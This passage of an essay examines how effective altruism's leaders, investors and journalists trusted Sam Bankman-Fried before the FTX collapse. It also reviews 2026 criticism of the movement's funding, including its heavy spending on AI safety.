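By 2022 Bankman-Fried had a fortune, and in less than nine months the Future Fund gave effective altruist causes more than $160 million, including $33 million for three organisations connected to MacAskill. While Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In August Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for the publication of *What We Owe the Future*, at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. TIME found nobody who accused the movement's leaders of a crime. MacAskill may have believed what he told Musk, but he had ample reason to qualify it.

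*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee's reply to the magazine, points out that the people who resigned in 2018 left before FTX existed, so they couldn't have known first-hand how the two companies later dealt with each other. That's fair, and the people who gave the warnings agree that they didn't foresee the fraud. But their warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried's dishonesty were still reason enough to stop recommending him.

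In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, published in Vox, Dylan Matthews (2022) described the movement's culture as "deeply immature and myopic". He blamed this culture and the dominance of philosophy, not earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He wanted effective altruists to take fewer risks and to copy older foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller, which have accountants and personnel departments. In *Reflections on Vox’s “How effective altruism let SBF happen”*, a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the philosopher Richard Chappell accepted the charge of immaturity but disagreed about philosophy. He argued that philosophy doesn't imply that a philosopher should have sole charge of a company, and that equally young anticapitalist activists would be no improvement. He thought the movement lacked respect for established procedures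 and for older people who understood why institutions have them.

Chappell calls himself "very pro-philosophy", so this diagnosis is convenient for him, but it fits what happened at Alameda in 2018. It fits the fraud less well, because inexperience might explain missing records but not sending a lender a false balance sheet. One commenter under Chappell's post noted that effective altruist organisations had no say in how FTX was run, and thought FTX should be compared with other cryptocurrency start-ups. Another cited the "Cynic's Golden Rule", that whoever has the gold makes the rules, and asked whether the movement was supposed to refuse Bankman-Fried's money. Having an accounts department wouldn't settle that question, because a charity that depends on one donor has a reason not to look too closely at him, however experienced its staff are.

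### Investors and other outsiders

People outside effective altruism also trusted Bankman-Fried, which makes the movement's culture a less obvious explanation for the scandal. Sequoia led a $400 million funding round for FTX, its second investment in the company, according to Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn’t*. In *EA, FTX, and SBF*, the economist Paul Romer quotes the profile on Sequoia's own website as saying that the firm's partners fell for him "after one Zoom". Michael Lewis, a former bond salesman who has spent years writing about finance, was "totally sold" after their first meeting, according to The Conversation's *Fallen crypto king Sam Bankman-Fried was perfectly positioned to make a religion*.

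Adam Fisher wrote the profile *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (2022) seven weeks before the bankruptcy. He explains that Bankman-Fried left Jane Street because he felt too secure there, and that to do the most good he needed a career in which he'd be "a coin toss away from going totally bust". Fisher means this as praise, though an investor might have taken it as a reason to check the accounts. The effective altruism movement had supplied Alameda's first staff and capital. It had also supplied the story of a billionaire who didn't want the money for himself, which FTX used in its advertisements.

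The investors were fooled somewhat differently from the movement's leaders. MacAskill had heard from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues but had no right to inspect FTX's accounts, whereas Sequoia could have insisted on better financial controls before it invested. Bankman-Fried lied to investors too, which partly excuses Sequoia, but checking a founder's claims is a large part of a venture capitalist's job. Politicians are harder to judge. Some received donations that Bankman-Fried had funded with customers' deposits, but accepting a donation doesn't show that they believed what he said.

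### The movement in 2026

Critics on the left now often describe effective altruism as a creed for the rich. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, adds that the movement didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy. This is close to Marriott's view that people often adopt beliefs for status and to fit in, and it may well be true of some donors. It doesn't fit Bankman-Fried, who was a utilitarian long before he had a fortune to justify. At about fourteen, in a story of his mother's that Noah retells, he came out of his bedroom to ask what kind of person dismisses an argument by calling it "the Repugnant Conclusion". (The philosopher Derek Parfit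 gave that name to the idea that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one.)

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis makes the more specific charge that much of the movement's AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships, and so goes to other effective altruists. He accepts that mosquito nets are a good use of money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the movement's largest grant-maker and granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58 per cent, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, while about $150 million, or 18 per cent, went to global health and development.

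Others made similar criticisms around the time of the collapse. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò and Stein warned that the movement could become a "playground for wealthy donors". Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* put the movement's spending on "movement building" at about $234 million and noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century mansion near Oxford.

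Davis's figures show what Coefficient Giving cares about, but they don't show favouritism. Any research grant pays researchers, and people in a small field tend to know one another. You'd need to know how many grants go to the grant-makers' friends, or how often outsiders apply and fail. Davis also argues that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic, an AI company he calls a leading safety organisation, has just sold shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. But investors are paying for a business that builds AI, and you can't tell from its valuation how much anyone spends on making AI safe. (Davis thinks the two are hard to separate, because safety research often makes the models more capable.)

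Abi Olvera (2026) had defended the movement a month earlier in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. Olvera, who was a diplomat in West Africa when she went to her first effective altruism conference in 2017, thinks the public mistakes a loud minority, the people who say AI will probably kill everyone, for the whole. Besides GiveWell's charities, she credits effective altruism with early money for campaigns to build more housing and with funding the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists only talk about doom, but not to Davis, who is counting grants, because 58 per cent of the largest funder's money isn't a minority. Olvera also says AI safety is turning into a separate movement, and that many of its recruits join because of AI and not because of effective altruism. This is a better reply to Davis, because if she is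 right, a fellowship in AI safety doesn't necessarily go to an effective altruist.

*Getting Good* (Harry Levov, 2026) gives a glimpse of the people effective altruism attracts. Levov attended a conference at a Sheraton near Times Square in October 2025, where he was given a grey T-shirt that said the world is awful, better than it was, and could still be much better. He had first heard Singer's story about the drowning child while working on a farm. He and his friends attacked it as they walked through the communal garden, but then it began to bother him. His account contrasts with the world of $438 tasting menus and suggests that Singer's story still attracts people who don't plan to get rich, though it doesn't show who controls the grants.

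The movement's dependence on a few large fortunes may have changed least. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), who regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult, predicted in September that Anthropic's share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. The sale went ahead in November. A listed company must publish audited accounts, which makes a second FTX less likely, but charities may still find it awkward to question their funders.

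Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, has also recently hired Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. You could call this insiders looking after their own, or a second chance for someone who confessed and testified. Jacobin reports that the appointment caused "considerable uproar". The complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018, by contrast, mostly stayed in private conversations and emails.
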